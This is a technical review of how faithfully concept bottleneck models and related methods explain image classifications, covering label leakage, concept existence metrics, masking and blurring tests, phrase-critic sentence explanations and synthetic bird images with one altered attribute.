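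With class-level labels, the species determines every attribute, so any few attributes that identify the species also determine all the others, with no error and no assumption of independence. A model could correctly detect the attributes of a bird's head and bill and infer its leg colour from them. Image-level labels weaken these links but don't remove them, since birds with a red breast often have a red belly too.

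The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it. Raman and colleagues suggest that training might find it because some tails in the bird photographs are hidden, and a model can predict a hidden tail's colour only from something else, such as the chest. In their masking experiments, covering the tail often left the tail-colour prediction unchanged.

### Two ways for an explanation to fail

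Saralajew and colleagues distinguish two failures that high class accuracy can hide. A model can predict the class from information that its attribute scores don't express. In a concept embedding model, for instance, the vector behind each score can carry species cues that the printed score doesn't show. The decimals of an ordinary score can also carry hidden information. An explanation based on the scores is then unfaithful, or at best incomplete.

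A model can also mislead when it predicts the class only from its attribute scores, because those scores are not grounded in the image, as in the zebra example. Conversely, a model might detect hooves very well but base its class prediction on something else entirely.

A test for one failure can miss the other. Researchers look for a bypass by trying to reconstruct the class predictions from the attribute scores alone, a test that a model working by lookup passes easily. Finding an ungrounded score requires changing the picture, for example by covering the hooves. A remedy for one failure also may not fix the other. Raman and colleagues tested one proposed remedy for leakage, a direct connection from the image to the class prediction, on artificial pictures of simple shapes. The attribute scores remained highly sensitive to pixels that should have been irrelevant.

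Ungrounded scores also help explain why a true correction can make the species prediction worse, as with the white-bellied terns. Suppose a person looks at the zebra's head, sees no hooves and changes that score from 1 to 0. Every zebra in training was labelled with hooves, so the class predictor has learned to treat their absence as evidence against "zebra". The total for "zebra" falls from 4.24 to 2.74, and a striped animal without hooves, such as a tiger, may then score higher. Saralajew and colleagues make this argument about a bird's beak, but they did not test corrections.

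### Whether leakage is a defect

Researchers usually call these problems leakage, meaning class information that attribute scores or internal vectors carry beyond what the named attributes express. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) showed that a class predictor can use the extra information in scores that are not limited to 0 or 1. Havasi and colleagues (2022) argued that leakage makes corrections unpredictable, because changing a score may also change whatever else it encodes. Both groups treat leakage as a defect, and Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025) do too. Their paper, *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposes two scores for measuring leakage and gives guidelines for reducing it.

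The formal definitions use mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. If $\hat{C}_j$ is the model's representation of attribute $j$, $C_j$ the label and $Y$ the class, there is leakage about the class when

$$I(\hat{C}_j; Y) > I(C_j; Y)$$

This definition of leakage compares a model's scores with the labels, so a model trained on class-level labels can have no measured leakage and still cite hooves in every picture of a zebra's head. Suppose half the photographs in a collection are of hoofed animals, and hooves are visible in 60 per cent of those. A class-level label for "hooves" carries 1 bit of information about the species, while the visible presence of hooves carries only about 0.4 bits. A score that reproduces the label exactly has no leakage by this definition, although it contains about 0.6 bits that visible hooves could not have supplied.

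Espinosa Zarlenga, a co-author of Raman and colleagues' paper, argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that some leakage is necessary because attribute lists are usually incomplete. Labelling is expensive, and nobody knows in advance which attributes a task will need. If "scales" is missing from the list, a model restricted to the listed attributes may be unable to recognise reptiles. The missing information has to reach the class prediction by some other route, or the model will be too inaccurate to use.

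Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. First, the representation of each attribute must split into a component that changes when a person corrects the attribute and a residual that doesn't. Second, the residuals must supply the information about the class that the image contains but the attributes lack, while the information about each attribute stays in the correctable component. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the class error after every attribute has been set to its label.

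In the main experiment, the models had only 22 of the 112 bird attributes. A CBM with very little leakage, whose class predictor was trained on the attribute labels, named the right species for 47.6 per cent of the photographs. A hybrid model with 500 extra unlabelled units and the new loss term reached 73.3 per cent. Its attribute scores matched the labels almost as well as the CBM's did, and correcting them by hand still improved its predictions. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, about as many as for two low-leakage models trained from different random starting points (4.45).

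The comparison of weights is less reassuring than it looks because five hundred small weights can together contribute more than five large ones. The extra units are the obvious source of most of the 26-point gain, and an explanation that lists only the top five attributes would omit their contribution. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions from an incomplete list either, so users may as well have the more accurate model.

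This defence is reasonable for an incomplete explanation, but not for one that is false of the image. Espinosa Zarlenga measures the accuracy of explanations by comparing attribute scores with labels, and the bird labels in these experiments are class-level. By that measure, a score of 1.00 for the hidden hooves is perfect. The conditions for benign leakage also refer to the labels, not to what is visible. Espinosa Zarlenga considers it legitimate to worry that models learn misleading correlations, but sets the worry aside as a general problem of neural networks.

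A model can use extra information without giving a false attribute score. A hybrid model can recognise the zebra from the shape of its head and keep that evidence in an unlabelled unit, with a low score for "hooves". Class-level labels push that score up, even when the attribute list is complete.

Researchers also disagree about whether the bird attributes are complete, meaning sufficient to identify the species. Espinosa Zarlenga treats the full set of 112 as complete because each species has its own list. Saralajew and colleagues call the dataset incomplete, and their best classifier identified the species from the workers' labels for a single photograph less than 40 per cent of the time. Both descriptions are right for the labels they refer to. Copying one list to every photograph of a species makes the attributes sufficient to identify it, partly by adding attributes that the photograph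 doesn't show.

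## How often explanations cite attributes that are not in the image

Class-level labels can lead a model to cite attributes that are not visible in the image, such as a zebra's hidden hooves. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) directly counted how often explanations cite absent attributes, by checking the highest-ranked attributes in a bird classifier's explanations against the labels. When the classifier named the right species, the attribute it ranked first was labelled present only 55 per cent of the time. If the labels are class-level, as they probably are, the attributes cited in the other 45 per cent of cases are missing from the species' own list, which is a different fault from citing an attribute that the species has but the image does not show.

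### Finding a direction for each attribute

The classifier was a post-hoc CBM. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) introduced this design as a way to turn an already trained network into a CBM with little extra training. The paper's bird network, a ResNet-18, was trained only to name the 200 species. It reduces each photograph to a list of numbers, called features, just before its final layer. The CBM computes a score for each attribute, such as "black wings", from these features.

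1. The researchers choose photographs labelled with black wings and an equal number labelled without them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 50 of each, and Aysel and colleagues used 100 of each in the version they evaluated.
2. The network computes the features of every chosen photograph.
3. A linear support vector machine finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of features, with as wide a margin as possible.
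4. The vector at right angles to this boundary becomes the attribute's direction, $c_j$.

A new photograph $x$ with features $f(x)$ gets a score of $s_j = c_j \cdot f(x)$ for attribute $j$. With only two features, a direction of $(2, -1)$ and a photograph with features $(3, 1)$ would give a score of $2 \times 3 - 1 \times 1 = 5$. A linear layer predicts the species from the 112 scores, as in an ordinary CBM.

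The direction reflects whatever separates the two groups of photographs, which may not be the wings. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their example photographs from the bird training data and used the same 112 attributes as Koh and colleagues. If they also used the majority-vote labels, their examples of black underparts could include white-bellied terns and birds whose underparts are not visible.

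A positive score for "black wings" also doesn't necessarily mean that the photograph falls on the black-winged side of the boundary, because the formula leaves out any offset between the boundary and the origin.

### The concept existence metric

To measure how many of the cited attributes are present, Aysel and colleagues rank the attributes of each photograph by class weight times attribute score, using the weights of the predicted species. Let $q_1, q_2, \dots$ be the attributes in this order and $\Lambda$ the set of attributes labelled present in the image. The concept existence metric for the top $l$ attributes is

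$$E_l = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{r=1}^{l} \mathbf{1}[q_r \in \Lambda]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the attribute is in the set and 0 if it isn't. For the invented explanation of the zebra's head, which ranked stripes first, hooves second and tail third, the result depends on who supplied the labels:

| Top attributes | Score with image-level labels | Score with class-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| stripes | 1 | 1 |
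| stripes, hooves | 1/2 | 1 |
| stripes, hooves, tail | 1/3 | 1 |

Aysel and colleagues averaged the metric over the bird test photographs. For comparison, they also ranked the attributes by score alone and by weight alone.

| Ranking | Photographs | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weight × score | all | 49.3% | 44.3% | 41.2% |
| weight × score | species correct | 55.4% | 49.1% | 45.8% |
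| score alone | all | 84.3% | 80.1% | 77.2% |
| score alone | species correct | 85.4% | 82.1% | 80.7% |
| weight alone | all | 39.2% | 37.9% | 37.1% |
| weight alone | species correct | 48.5% | 46.8% | 44.8% |

The ranking by weight times score matters most, because those products add up to the prediction. Even when the model predicted the right species, nearly three of its top five attributes were not labelled present. The model classified 59.1 per cent of the photographs correctly, which implies that its first-ranked attribute was labelled present in about 40 per cent of the photographs it misclassified. The explanations still did better than chance, because an attribute picked at random would probably be labelled present only 13 to 25 per cent of the time.

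Aysel and colleagues print six randomly selected photographs with the top five attributes for each. Only ten of these 30 attributes are labelled present. None of the five for a brown pelican is labelled present, and one of them is a bill shorter than the head. The list for an American redstart, a bird with a black throat, has "white throat" in first place and also includes "black throat".

Some of these misses may not be mistakes by the model. Like "tusks" in an explanation for "zebra", "white throat" could rank first for the redstart because the model gave that attribute a low score, and the low score counted in the redstart's favour. The existence metric would still record a miss, and the published averages don't separate such cases from errors. Either way, the words "white throat" alone mislead a reader, but correcting how an explanation is printed is much simpler than correcting a bad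 attribute score.

The high figures for ranking by score alone also need caution, because a method that named the same few common attributes for every bird would do well on the existence metric without examining the photographs. Black eyes, for example, are common among birds. Some attributes may also score high in almost every picture because the scores leave out each boundary's offset. An existence score of 84 per cent is therefore possible even if the explanations hardly vary from bird to bird.

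### Which labels count as "present"

Aysel and colleagues define $\Lambda$ separately for each image and say that the metric requires per-image annotations. But they describe their data as having 112 binary labels, and that set of attributes comes from Koh and colleagues' majority voting procedure. Saralajew and colleagues used the original workers' labels for the same 112 attributes in their audit, but Aysel and colleagues don't say whether they did the same. They more likely used class-level labels, since the 112-attribute data usually comes in that form.

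If the labels are class-level, the metric counts a species' leg colour as present even in a photograph that does not show the legs, so it misses the errors that class-level labels encourage. A model that cited only attributes listed for the species would score 100 per cent on every photograph it classified correctly, even if none of them were visible.

Class-level labels can also make explanations seem worse than they are. If a model correctly cites the white belly of an unusual tern, the metric counts a miss because the species is labelled as having a black one. The audit's disagreement rates allow a rough correction for both kinds of error. Workers failed to confirm between a quarter and a half of the "yes" labels, and saw about 15 per cent of the attributes labelled "no". If the cited attributes have typical disagreement rates, between 28 and 42 of the 55 points for the first-ranked attribute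 still count as present, as do about 7 of the other 45. The existence score then falls from 55 per cent to between 34 and 48 per cent.

This range is only an estimate, because the attributes that explanations cite may be easier or harder to see than the rest, and the workers made mistakes. A proper measurement would take little work. Aysel and colleagues note that only the top-ranked attributes of each image need labels. Checking the top five for 200 photographs would take 1,000 judgements.

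### The concept global importance metric

An explanation can also describe a whole class, by listing the attributes with the largest weights for that species. To assess such explanations, Aysel and colleagues compare the model's weights with a table of annotators' values, between 0 and 1, for each species and attribute. Their concept global importance metric is the cosine similarity of the two. For attribute $j$, let $w_j$ be the list of its weights across the 200 species and $v_j$ the matching list from the table. Then

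$$G_j = \frac{w_j \cdot v_j}{\lVert w_j \rVert \, \lVert v_j \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the weights are proportional to the table, and a negative value means they tend to point the opposite way. Suppose two of three species have the attribute, so $v_j = (1, 1, 0)$. If the weights are $(2, -1, 0.5)$, the metric is about 0.31. One other version replaces the weights with the average attribute scores of correctly classified photographs, and another replaces them with those averages multiplied by the weights. Each version can also compare the 112 attributes within one species instead of the 200 species for one attribute.

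Most of the results were far from 1. With the weights alone, "solid tail pattern" had one of the highest values, 0.64, but about a dozen of the 112 attributes had negative values, including "black eye colour" at −0.63. Using average scores instead raised "black eye colour" to 0.82 but made many other attributes negative. Multiplying the weights by the average scores gave mostly positive values, commonly between 0.2 and 0.5. In the comparison by species, the weights for the spotted catbird and the pelagic cormorant had almost no similarity to the annotators' table.

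Aysel and colleagues take these low values as a sign that the explanations are unreliable. But the comparison has a weakness, because different weights can produce identical predictions. Adding 2 to an attribute's weight for every species raises every species' total by the same amount, so the predicted species doesn't change. In the three-species example, the weights become $(4, 1, 2.5)$ and the metric rises from 0.31 to 0.73. A value of −0.63 for black eyes may therefore be poor evidence of how the model tells species apart.

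Adding a constant to all the weights for "black eyes" leaves every prediction the same, but it can move that attribute to the top of an explanation or out of it, so it can also change the existence metric. Training produces one particular set of weights, but not because that set gives the best explanations.

### Why the reasons are so often wrong

Aysel and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to correlations between attributes. Animals with hooves are often four-legged and eat grass, so a network may be responding to these other properties when it predicts "hooves". They also used a concept location metric to test where in the image the attribute scores came from, and often found that they came from the wrong part of the bird or the whole bird. Correlation is a plausible cause, but they didn't test it by training on data with less correlated attributes. It could easily explain why a network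 predicts a leg colour for a bird without visible legs, but predicting a white throat for a black-throated bird needs further explanation.

The final layer can predict species from attribute scores that don't mean what their names suggest. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the attribute directions with random ones and found that class accuracy could remain competitive. Suppose, for example, that a network has two features, $a$ and $b$, and recognises zebras by $a$ alone. Someone labels the score $a + b$ "hooves" and the score $a - b$ "tail", though neither score measures the attribute it is named after. The final layer can recover $a$ by adding the scores and halving the result. It then recognises zebras as well as before, but its explanations cite "hooves" and "tail".

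Schmalwasser and colleagues prove the general version for features that vary in only $m$ independent ways. With at least $m$ random directions, a suitable final layer can reconstruct the features exactly and reproduce the original network's predictions. Real features needn't meet this condition exactly, but the result shows why class accuracy is a poor guide to whether the attributes are meaningful. Yet Aysel and colleagues chose their model by class accuracy. They trained ten versions, with accuracies from 25.3 to 59.1 per cent, and evaluated the explanations of the most accurate one. Another version might have given better or worse explanations.

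Errors in the example labels can make the directions wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that random label errors tend to cancel out, while consistent ones, such as those from a labelling method that always reports "sky" and "clouds" together, change what a direction represents. They studied labels generated by vision-language models, but the argument seems to apply equally to species lists, which repeat the same error for every photograph of a white-bellied tern.

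### Reasons written as sentences

Explanations written in ordinary sentences had a similar problem years earlier. In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) set out to improve a 2016 generator that wrote such sentences. For example, it justified "cardinal" by the bird's red colour, red beak and black face. The generator was a recurrent network that wrote each sentence one word at a time, given the photograph and the species the classifier had predicted. Its training rewarded it for predicting the words of human descriptions and for writing sentences that distinguish the species from others.

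Each photograph had its own ten human descriptions, so class-level attribute labels did not cause this generator's errors. It could still mention unseen attributes because it was given the predicted species, and training rewarded it for naming a typical attribute of that species even if the bird in the picture didn't show it. Hendricks and colleagues write that a generator may learn to mention a common attribute of a class "without even looking at the image".

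Their remedy, the phrase-critic, is a second network that chooses among the generator's sentences. It works in four steps.

1. The generator produces 100 candidate sentences for a photograph.
2. A set of grammatical rules extracts the attribute phrases from each sentence, such as "red beak" and "black face".
3. A grounding model, trained on a general collection of labelled scenes called Visual Genome, finds the image region that best matches each phrase and gives the match a score.
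4. The phrase-critic combines the phrases, regions and match scores into one relevance score for the sentence. Among the sentences that are fluent enough, the one with the highest relevance score becomes the explanation.

The match scores aren't comparable between body parts, so they can't simply be averaged. A correct match for "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correct match for "yellow eye", since a belly has less definite edges. The phrase-critic has to learn what counts as a good score for each kind of phrase.

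It learns from pairs of right and wrong sentences. Hendricks and colleagues made ten wrong sentences for each photograph by swapping attributes in a correct description, for instance changing "red head" to "black head" or "yellow belly" to "yellow beak". Sentences borrowed from other photographs worked less well, because they were often either obviously wrong or accidentally true. For each pair, training minimises

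$$\max(0,\; S_{\text{wrong}} - S_{\text{right}} + 1)$$

where $S$ is the relevance score. If the right sentence scores 1.5 and the wrong one 1.2, the loss is 0.7, and training pushes the scores apart. The loss reaches zero once the right sentence leads by at least 1.

Most of these swaps train the critic to detect wrong colours and give it less training on hidden parts. The grounding model always returns its best region, even when the part isn't in the photograph, so the critic can detect an absent part only from a poor match. A swap can also produce a true sentence by accident, since a bird with a yellow belly may have a yellow beak too.

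*Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test on 100 random photographs. In the sentences chosen by the critic, 85 per cent of the attributes fitted the image, compared with 79 per cent in sentences chosen for fluency alone. For the larger evaluation, Hendricks and colleagues sampled 2,000 test photographs and asked three crowdworkers per phrase whether they could see it in the image. At least two had to agree.

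| How the sentence was chosen | Correct phrases | Sentences with every phrase correct |
|---|---|---|
| fluency alone | 76.64% | 52.10% |
| average match score | 76.32% | 49.85% |
| phrase-critic | 77.96% | 61.97% |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for whole sentences (51.49, 47.74 and 59.67 per cent), but the order is the same. Without the critic, nearly a quarter of the phrases and about half of the sentences failed the check.

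The critic improved accuracy by just over one percentage point for phrases but by eight to ten for whole sentences. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that this is because they trained it to compare sentences. It may also have preferred sentences that made fewer claims. If errors were independent, the table's figures would imply about 2.5 phrases per sentence without the critic and 1.9 with it. Or the remaining errors may have been concentrated in fewer sentences. A shorter explanation with no false reasons may be an improvement, but it doesn't mean the system has become much better at judging individual attributes.

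The automatic tests gave mixed results for the birds. With the critic, the region found for a head phrase contained the dataset's marked head point in 74 per cent of cases, up from 59 per cent with fluency alone. The gains were small for beaks and bellies, and for eyes the average match score did better than the critic (61 against 57 per cent). These figures measure whether the system found the right place, not whether it got the colour right.

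The critic did much better on FOIL, a set of image captions, some of which contain one wrong word, such as "boat" for a train. After training on FOIL's own examples, it judged 87 per cent of the captions correctly, compared with 64 per cent for the best earlier system in the comparison. It identified the wrong word 74 per cent of the time and replaced it correctly 50 per cent of the time. Detecting a missing boat is closer to the hidden-hooves problem than correcting a beak colour is, but a whole missing object is probably easier to notice than a missing foot.

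### Ranked attributes and sentences compared

We can't tell from the two counts whether sentences are more truthful than ranked attributes. About 77 per cent of the generator's phrases passed, compared with 41 to 55 per cent of the post-hoc CBM's top attributes. But the generator could produce any phrases, including easy ones such as "red bird", while the post-hoc CBM had to rank a fixed list of 112 attributes. The checks also differed. Crowdworkers judged the photographs, so they could reject a phrase about feet that were out of view, which would count as correct under class-level labels. The published percentages don't separate phrases rejected because the part was hidden from those rejected because the colour was wrong.

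Both counts also fail to show whether the classifier relied on the cited attribute. The ranked attributes come from the calculation that selects the species, although a score called "black wings" may respond to something other than wings. The sentences have a weaker connection to the classifier, because a separate network writes them after the prediction. Hendricks and colleagues say they want rationalisations, meaning evidence that supports the decision, rather than an account of the classifier's internal workings. If the classifier recognised a cardinal from its crest and the sentence cited its red beak, the crowdworkers would rightly mark the phrase as correct, even though the beak played no part in the prediction.

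## What happens to attribute scores when the body part is hidden or changed

Comparing an explanation with the photograph shows whether a cited attribute is visible, but not what produced its score. To find that out, researchers hide or alter the evidence for one attribute in the photograph, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether that attribute's score changes.

Someone could take a photograph of a whole zebra, paint grass over the feet, and run the model again. The hooves score should drop if it came from the hooves, and stay about the same if it came from the stripes or the species.

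A drop in the hooves score after the feet are painted over proves little by itself, because painting over any part of the picture might lower the score. The test needs a control, such as a second edit that covers a similar area of the flank. If the score depends on the feet, it should fall much further when they are covered than when part of the flank is.

### Missing bills and correlated attributes

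Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, trained the attribute-predicting half of a CBM on the usual 112 bird attributes. They then edited a photograph of a bird, removing the bill in one version and the whole head in another, and looked at three bill attributes: black, shorter than the head, and "all-purpose" in shape. The network still predicted all three with high confidence when the bill was gone, and two of them when the head was gone. This is only an illustration, since real photographs usually need editing by hand and there was no control edit.

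A common attribute such as a short bill can keep its score despite this much damage, even if the species is in doubt, because nearly all the plausible birds may have one. Similarly, "hooves" kept its full score when the animal could have been a zebra or a horse.

Heidemann and colleagues suspected that the network was predicting some attributes from others that usually occur with them. For each pair of attributes, they compared the network's accuracy on test photographs labelled with both or neither to its accuracy on those labelled with exactly one. They used balanced accuracy, which gives "yes" and "no" labels equal weight. A network that detected each attribute separately should do about equally well on both groups.

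For strongly correlated pairs of attributes, the network did worse on photographs with exactly one of the two. It did better on such photographs when the two attributes rarely occur together. Few pairs were strongly affected, because only 119 of the 5,095 pairs compared had a correlation above 0.6.

This is consistent with a network that uses one attribute as a stand-in for another, but species lookup could produce the same pattern. Few species have a yellow breast without a yellow belly, so a network that mistakes one of them for another species will probably pick one that has both or neither, and get one of the two attributes wrong.

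Heidemann and colleagues studied correlated attributes using generated pictures of two to four simple 3D objects, so the network had no species from which to infer the attributes. The attributes were six shapes, including a ring and a faceted ball. The researchers made these two shapes occur together more and more often in the training pictures, then tested the network on pictures in which the two occurred independently. The network kept recognising rings, but its accuracy on faceted balls dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at lower correlations when it had less training data. When the two shapes always occurred together in training, accuracy was 99.5 per cent for rings and 43.1 per cent for faceted balls.

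Generated pictures also allow a proper removal test, because the researchers can produce the same scene without one of its shapes. They measure how often the prediction for a correctly detected shape switches to "not present" after the shape is removed. This test revealed that a network trained at a correlation of 0.89 on half the data had not learned the faceted ball properly. Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal this, because the test pictures had the same correlation as the training pictures.

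At a correlation of 0.94, giving more weight to training pictures with only one of the two shapes raised accuracy on faceted balls from 71.9 to 80.6 per cent, which supports the idea that correlation was the cause. With class-level labels, although this method could use tigers to teach a network that striped animals need not have hooves, it could not teach the network to notice when a zebra's hooves are hidden, because every zebra photograph is labelled "hooves".

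### Covering the right part and the wrong part

Raman and colleagues ran the test, with a control, across the bird dataset. The dataset records the position of each body part, so they could cover parts automatically. They blacked out everything within 30 per cent of the image's width from the centre of a part, except pixels closer to the centre of another part.

Let $s_j(x)$ be the score for attribute $j$ on photograph $x$, and let $x^{(j)}$ be the same photograph with that attribute's body part covered. The relevant masking score is the average change over all $k$ attributes:

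$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left|s_j(x^{(j)}) - s_j(x)\right|$$

The irrelevant masking score is the same average with a different part covered, one that doesn't overlap with the attribute's own part. Grounded scores should give a high first number and a low second one. On the birds, the two were almost equal:

| Model | Attribute's own part covered | Another part covered |
|---|---|---|
| plain CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
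| label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |

ProbCBM, a CBM variant, represents each attribute by a probability distribution over vectors to express uncertainty. In a label-free CBM, a language model lists the attributes and a vision-language model scores them, without human attribute labels.

Saralajew and colleagues describe the results for the concept embedding model and ProbCBM as changes in attribute accuracy of at most 3.5 points, but the numbers are changes in score. Score and accuracy can change by very different amounts. For example, a score that falls from 0.95 to 0.60 has changed by 0.35 but still counts as a "yes" at the usual cut-off of 0.5, so accuracy stays the same.

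The small size of the changes is weaker evidence than it seems because the average includes attributes that the bird lacks. Covering a white tail need not affect a "red tail" score that was already near 0. Earlier estimates put the share of "yes" labels at 13% to 25%, so the average change would be only 0.13 to 0.25 even if covering a part took every "yes" score from 1 to 0 and left the others at 0. The plain CBM's 0.113 is not far below that range. Covering the wrong part changed the scores almost as much, which is stronger evidence.

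Raman and colleagues suggest that concept embedding models and ProbCBMs may help with the problem. The bird results give little support for this, because these models' scores changed less no matter which part was covered. A score that did not depend on the image at all would do well on the control, but it would not be grounded.

Their tests on artificial pictures show that the measure can detect grounded scores. Each picture has shapes in fixed positions, each independently chosen to be a triangle or a square. For a plain CBM, covering the relevant shape changed the scores by 0.500 on average, while covering another shape changed them by only 0.052. We would expect a change of 0.5 if the network gave the same answer for every covered shape and was therefore wrong half the time. The concept embedding model did much worse, because covering another shape changed its scores almost as much (0.355)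 as covering the relevant one (0.380). These figures need some caution because the caption of the table they come from describes the masking test on artificial pictures as omitted.

Photographs of real scenes from the COCO dataset, where the attributes are objects such as bowls and spoons, gave a result in between. Covering the object an attribute names changed a plain CBM's score for that attribute by 0.144, compared with 0.095 for covering another object. COCO labels describe individual images, which may have helped, but whole objects are also easier to separate than parts of one bird.

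Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested label-free CBMs in a similar way in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*. They drew boxes around the body parts in 300 bird photographs and blacked out the relevant box. They then compared the scores before and after for attributes that GPT-4o, which can interpret images, had judged to be present.

One label-free CBM kept 87 per cent of its attribute score on average. Another, VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to decide which attributes a training image shows, kept 90 per cent. Jeon and colleagues' model, trained to tie attributes to image regions, kept 79 per cent. On ImageNet photographs of 398 kinds of animal, the figures were higher, at 94, 99 and 88 per cent.

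Percentages like these make the scores seem less responsive than they were. Jeon and colleagues pass each raw score through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. They treat a negative raw score as a prediction that the attribute is absent, and the sigmoid turns a raw score of zero into 0.5, so 0.5 is the border between "present" and "absent". The first model's scores fell by 0.11 on average, which implies that they started at about 0.86. A score that fell from 0.86 to 0.5 would still have kept 58 per cent of its value.

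The first model's scores moved about three-tenths of the way to that border, VLG-CBM's about a fifth, and those of Jeon and colleagues' own model about half. So on average, all three models still predicted the attribute after its body part had disappeared.

Jeon and colleagues don't report results for blacking out a different part, so some of the drop may come from damage to the picture in general. Raman and colleagues' label-free CBM responded equally to the right part and the wrong one, which makes this more likely. Label-free CBMs don't train on human class-level attribute labels, so such labels can't be the only cause of ungrounded scores.

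### What blurring a part did to the scores

For each attribute labelled present, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the matching body part, instead of blacking it out, and measured how far the attribute's score fell. As controls, they used random masks and blurred unrelated parts. They tested a concept embedding model and a restricted model that computes each score from a small patch of the image, both trained on class-level labels. The drops given below for the control masks are derived from the differences they report.

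| | Concept embedding model | Local-patch model |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the scores | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Drop with the matching part blurred | 0.034 | 0.437 |
| Drop under a random mask | 0.017 | 0.082 |
| Drop with an unrelated part blurred | 0.031 | 0.284 |

The two drops are not directly comparable, so they don't show that the local-patch model responds 13 times as strongly. Its scores are cosine similarities, while the concept embedding model's are probabilities. Halving 0.437 would adjust for cosine similarities having twice the range, but not for the sigmoid, which makes probabilities change very little near 0 and 1. If a raw score falls from 6 to 3, for example, the probability falls by only 0.045, from 0.998 to 0.953.

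The two models also use different networks. Saralajew and colleagues cropped the photographs around the bird for the local-patch model but not for the concept embedding model. They tested the two on different sets of photographs and attributes, with about 69,000 pairs for the first and 26,000 for the second.

Comparisons within each model are safer than comparisons between models. In the concept embedding model, blurring an unrelated body part lowered an attribute's score about nine-tenths as much as blurring the part the attribute describes, so the score barely depended on which part was blurred. The choice of part mattered more in the local-patch model, but blurring an unrelated part still had about two-thirds of the effect of blurring the right one.

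The local-patch model's average also combines very different results for the head and for other body parts. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head attributes by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for those parts' attributes by only 0.135. Saralajew and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses the head as evidence for attributes of the rest of the body. The most direct check would be to blur only the head and measure the change in scores for wing, belly and tail attributes.

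Blurring the matching part also changed the concept embedding model's species prediction in 19.4 per cent of cases. The vectors behind its scores can change while the scores stay nearly the same, so a reader who saw only the scores would not learn why the predicted species had changed. But Saralajew and colleagues don't report how often random masks changed the species, so some of these changes may have been unrelated to the blurred part.

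### Why a score can stay high when its part is hidden

An attribute's score can drop only slightly when its body part is hidden or changed, even if the model uses that part. Many of the bird attributes are colours, and a black wing is still dark after blurring, so a score for "black wings" could rightly stay high if enough of the colour remains. Black paint hides a white tail but may look like a black one. Raman and colleagues repeated their masking with the average colour of the training images and again found no clear difference between masking the right part and masking the wrong one, so black paint alone is unlikely to have caused their result.

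An edited photograph also looks unlike anything in the training data, so its scores may be unreliable. Control masks help because they damage the picture without removing the evidence for the attribute. They work best if they cover a similar area of the bird, since a patch on the background may remove nothing that the network uses. This could explain why random masks had less effect than masks over unrelated body parts.

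Redundant evidence is harder to rule out. Suppose a network adds 4 to its raw score for "white tail" when it detects a white tail, and another 4 when it detects a white breast. With both visible, the raw score is 8 and the probability is 0.9997. Hiding the tail lowers the raw score to 4 but the probability only to 0.982, even though the network uses the tail as much as the breast. Hiding the breast alone would have the same small effect, so a control that covers one other part at a time can't reveal the redundancy.

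Raman and colleagues varied the size of the mask over the tail from 1 to 30 per cent of the image's width, this time also covering neighbouring parts that fell within the radius. Among predictions made with at least 75 per cent confidence, larger masks changed the scores more, but even large ones did not change them much. Hiding the tail and breast together, or showing the tail alone, would test the example above more directly.

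Redundancy matters less if the question is whether explanations cite absent attributes. If a part is fully hidden and its score stays high, the model is predicting an absent attribute, but this doesn't show that the model ignores the part when it is visible. Changing the part so that it contradicts the rest of the bird would test that better.

### Birds with one changed attribute

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests models on synthetic pictures of familiar species, each with one attribute changed, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. A model should report yellow if it detects the crown's colour, but blue if it recognises the species and infers the colour from that.

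Image generators have a similar weakness. When the researchers asked FLUX, a model that generates images from text, for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, it drew an ordinary Blue Jay. FLUX is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture appears. Bader and colleagues modified this process in a method they call tied diffusion guidance:

1. The generator starts two pictures from the same noise. The prompt for one is "a photo of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown", and the prompt for the other is "a photo of a bird with a yellow crown".
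2. At each step, it predicts the noise to remove from each picture.
3. Where the two predictions are similar, it uses their average for both pictures. Where they differ more, each picture keeps its own.
4. The share of averaged values shrinks over time, and the pictures finish independently. The researchers keep the Blue Jay and discard the other bird.

If $t$ runs from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, the share of averaged values is 1 until $t$ reaches $t_{\max}$ and 0 after it passes $t_{\min}$. In between, it is

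$$\eta = \left(\frac{t - t_{\min}}{t_{\max} - t_{\min}}\right)^{k}$$

For colours, Bader and colleagues set $t_{\max} = 0.9$, $t_{\min} = 0.2$ and $k = 10$. The second picture's share drops quickly, to 35 per cent at $t = 0.83$ and 0.1 per cent at $t = 0.55$, so it influences the Blue Jay mainly at the start. For shapes and patterns, which are harder to change, the second prompt names a species that has the wanted attribute, such as a song sparrow for a cone-shaped beak.

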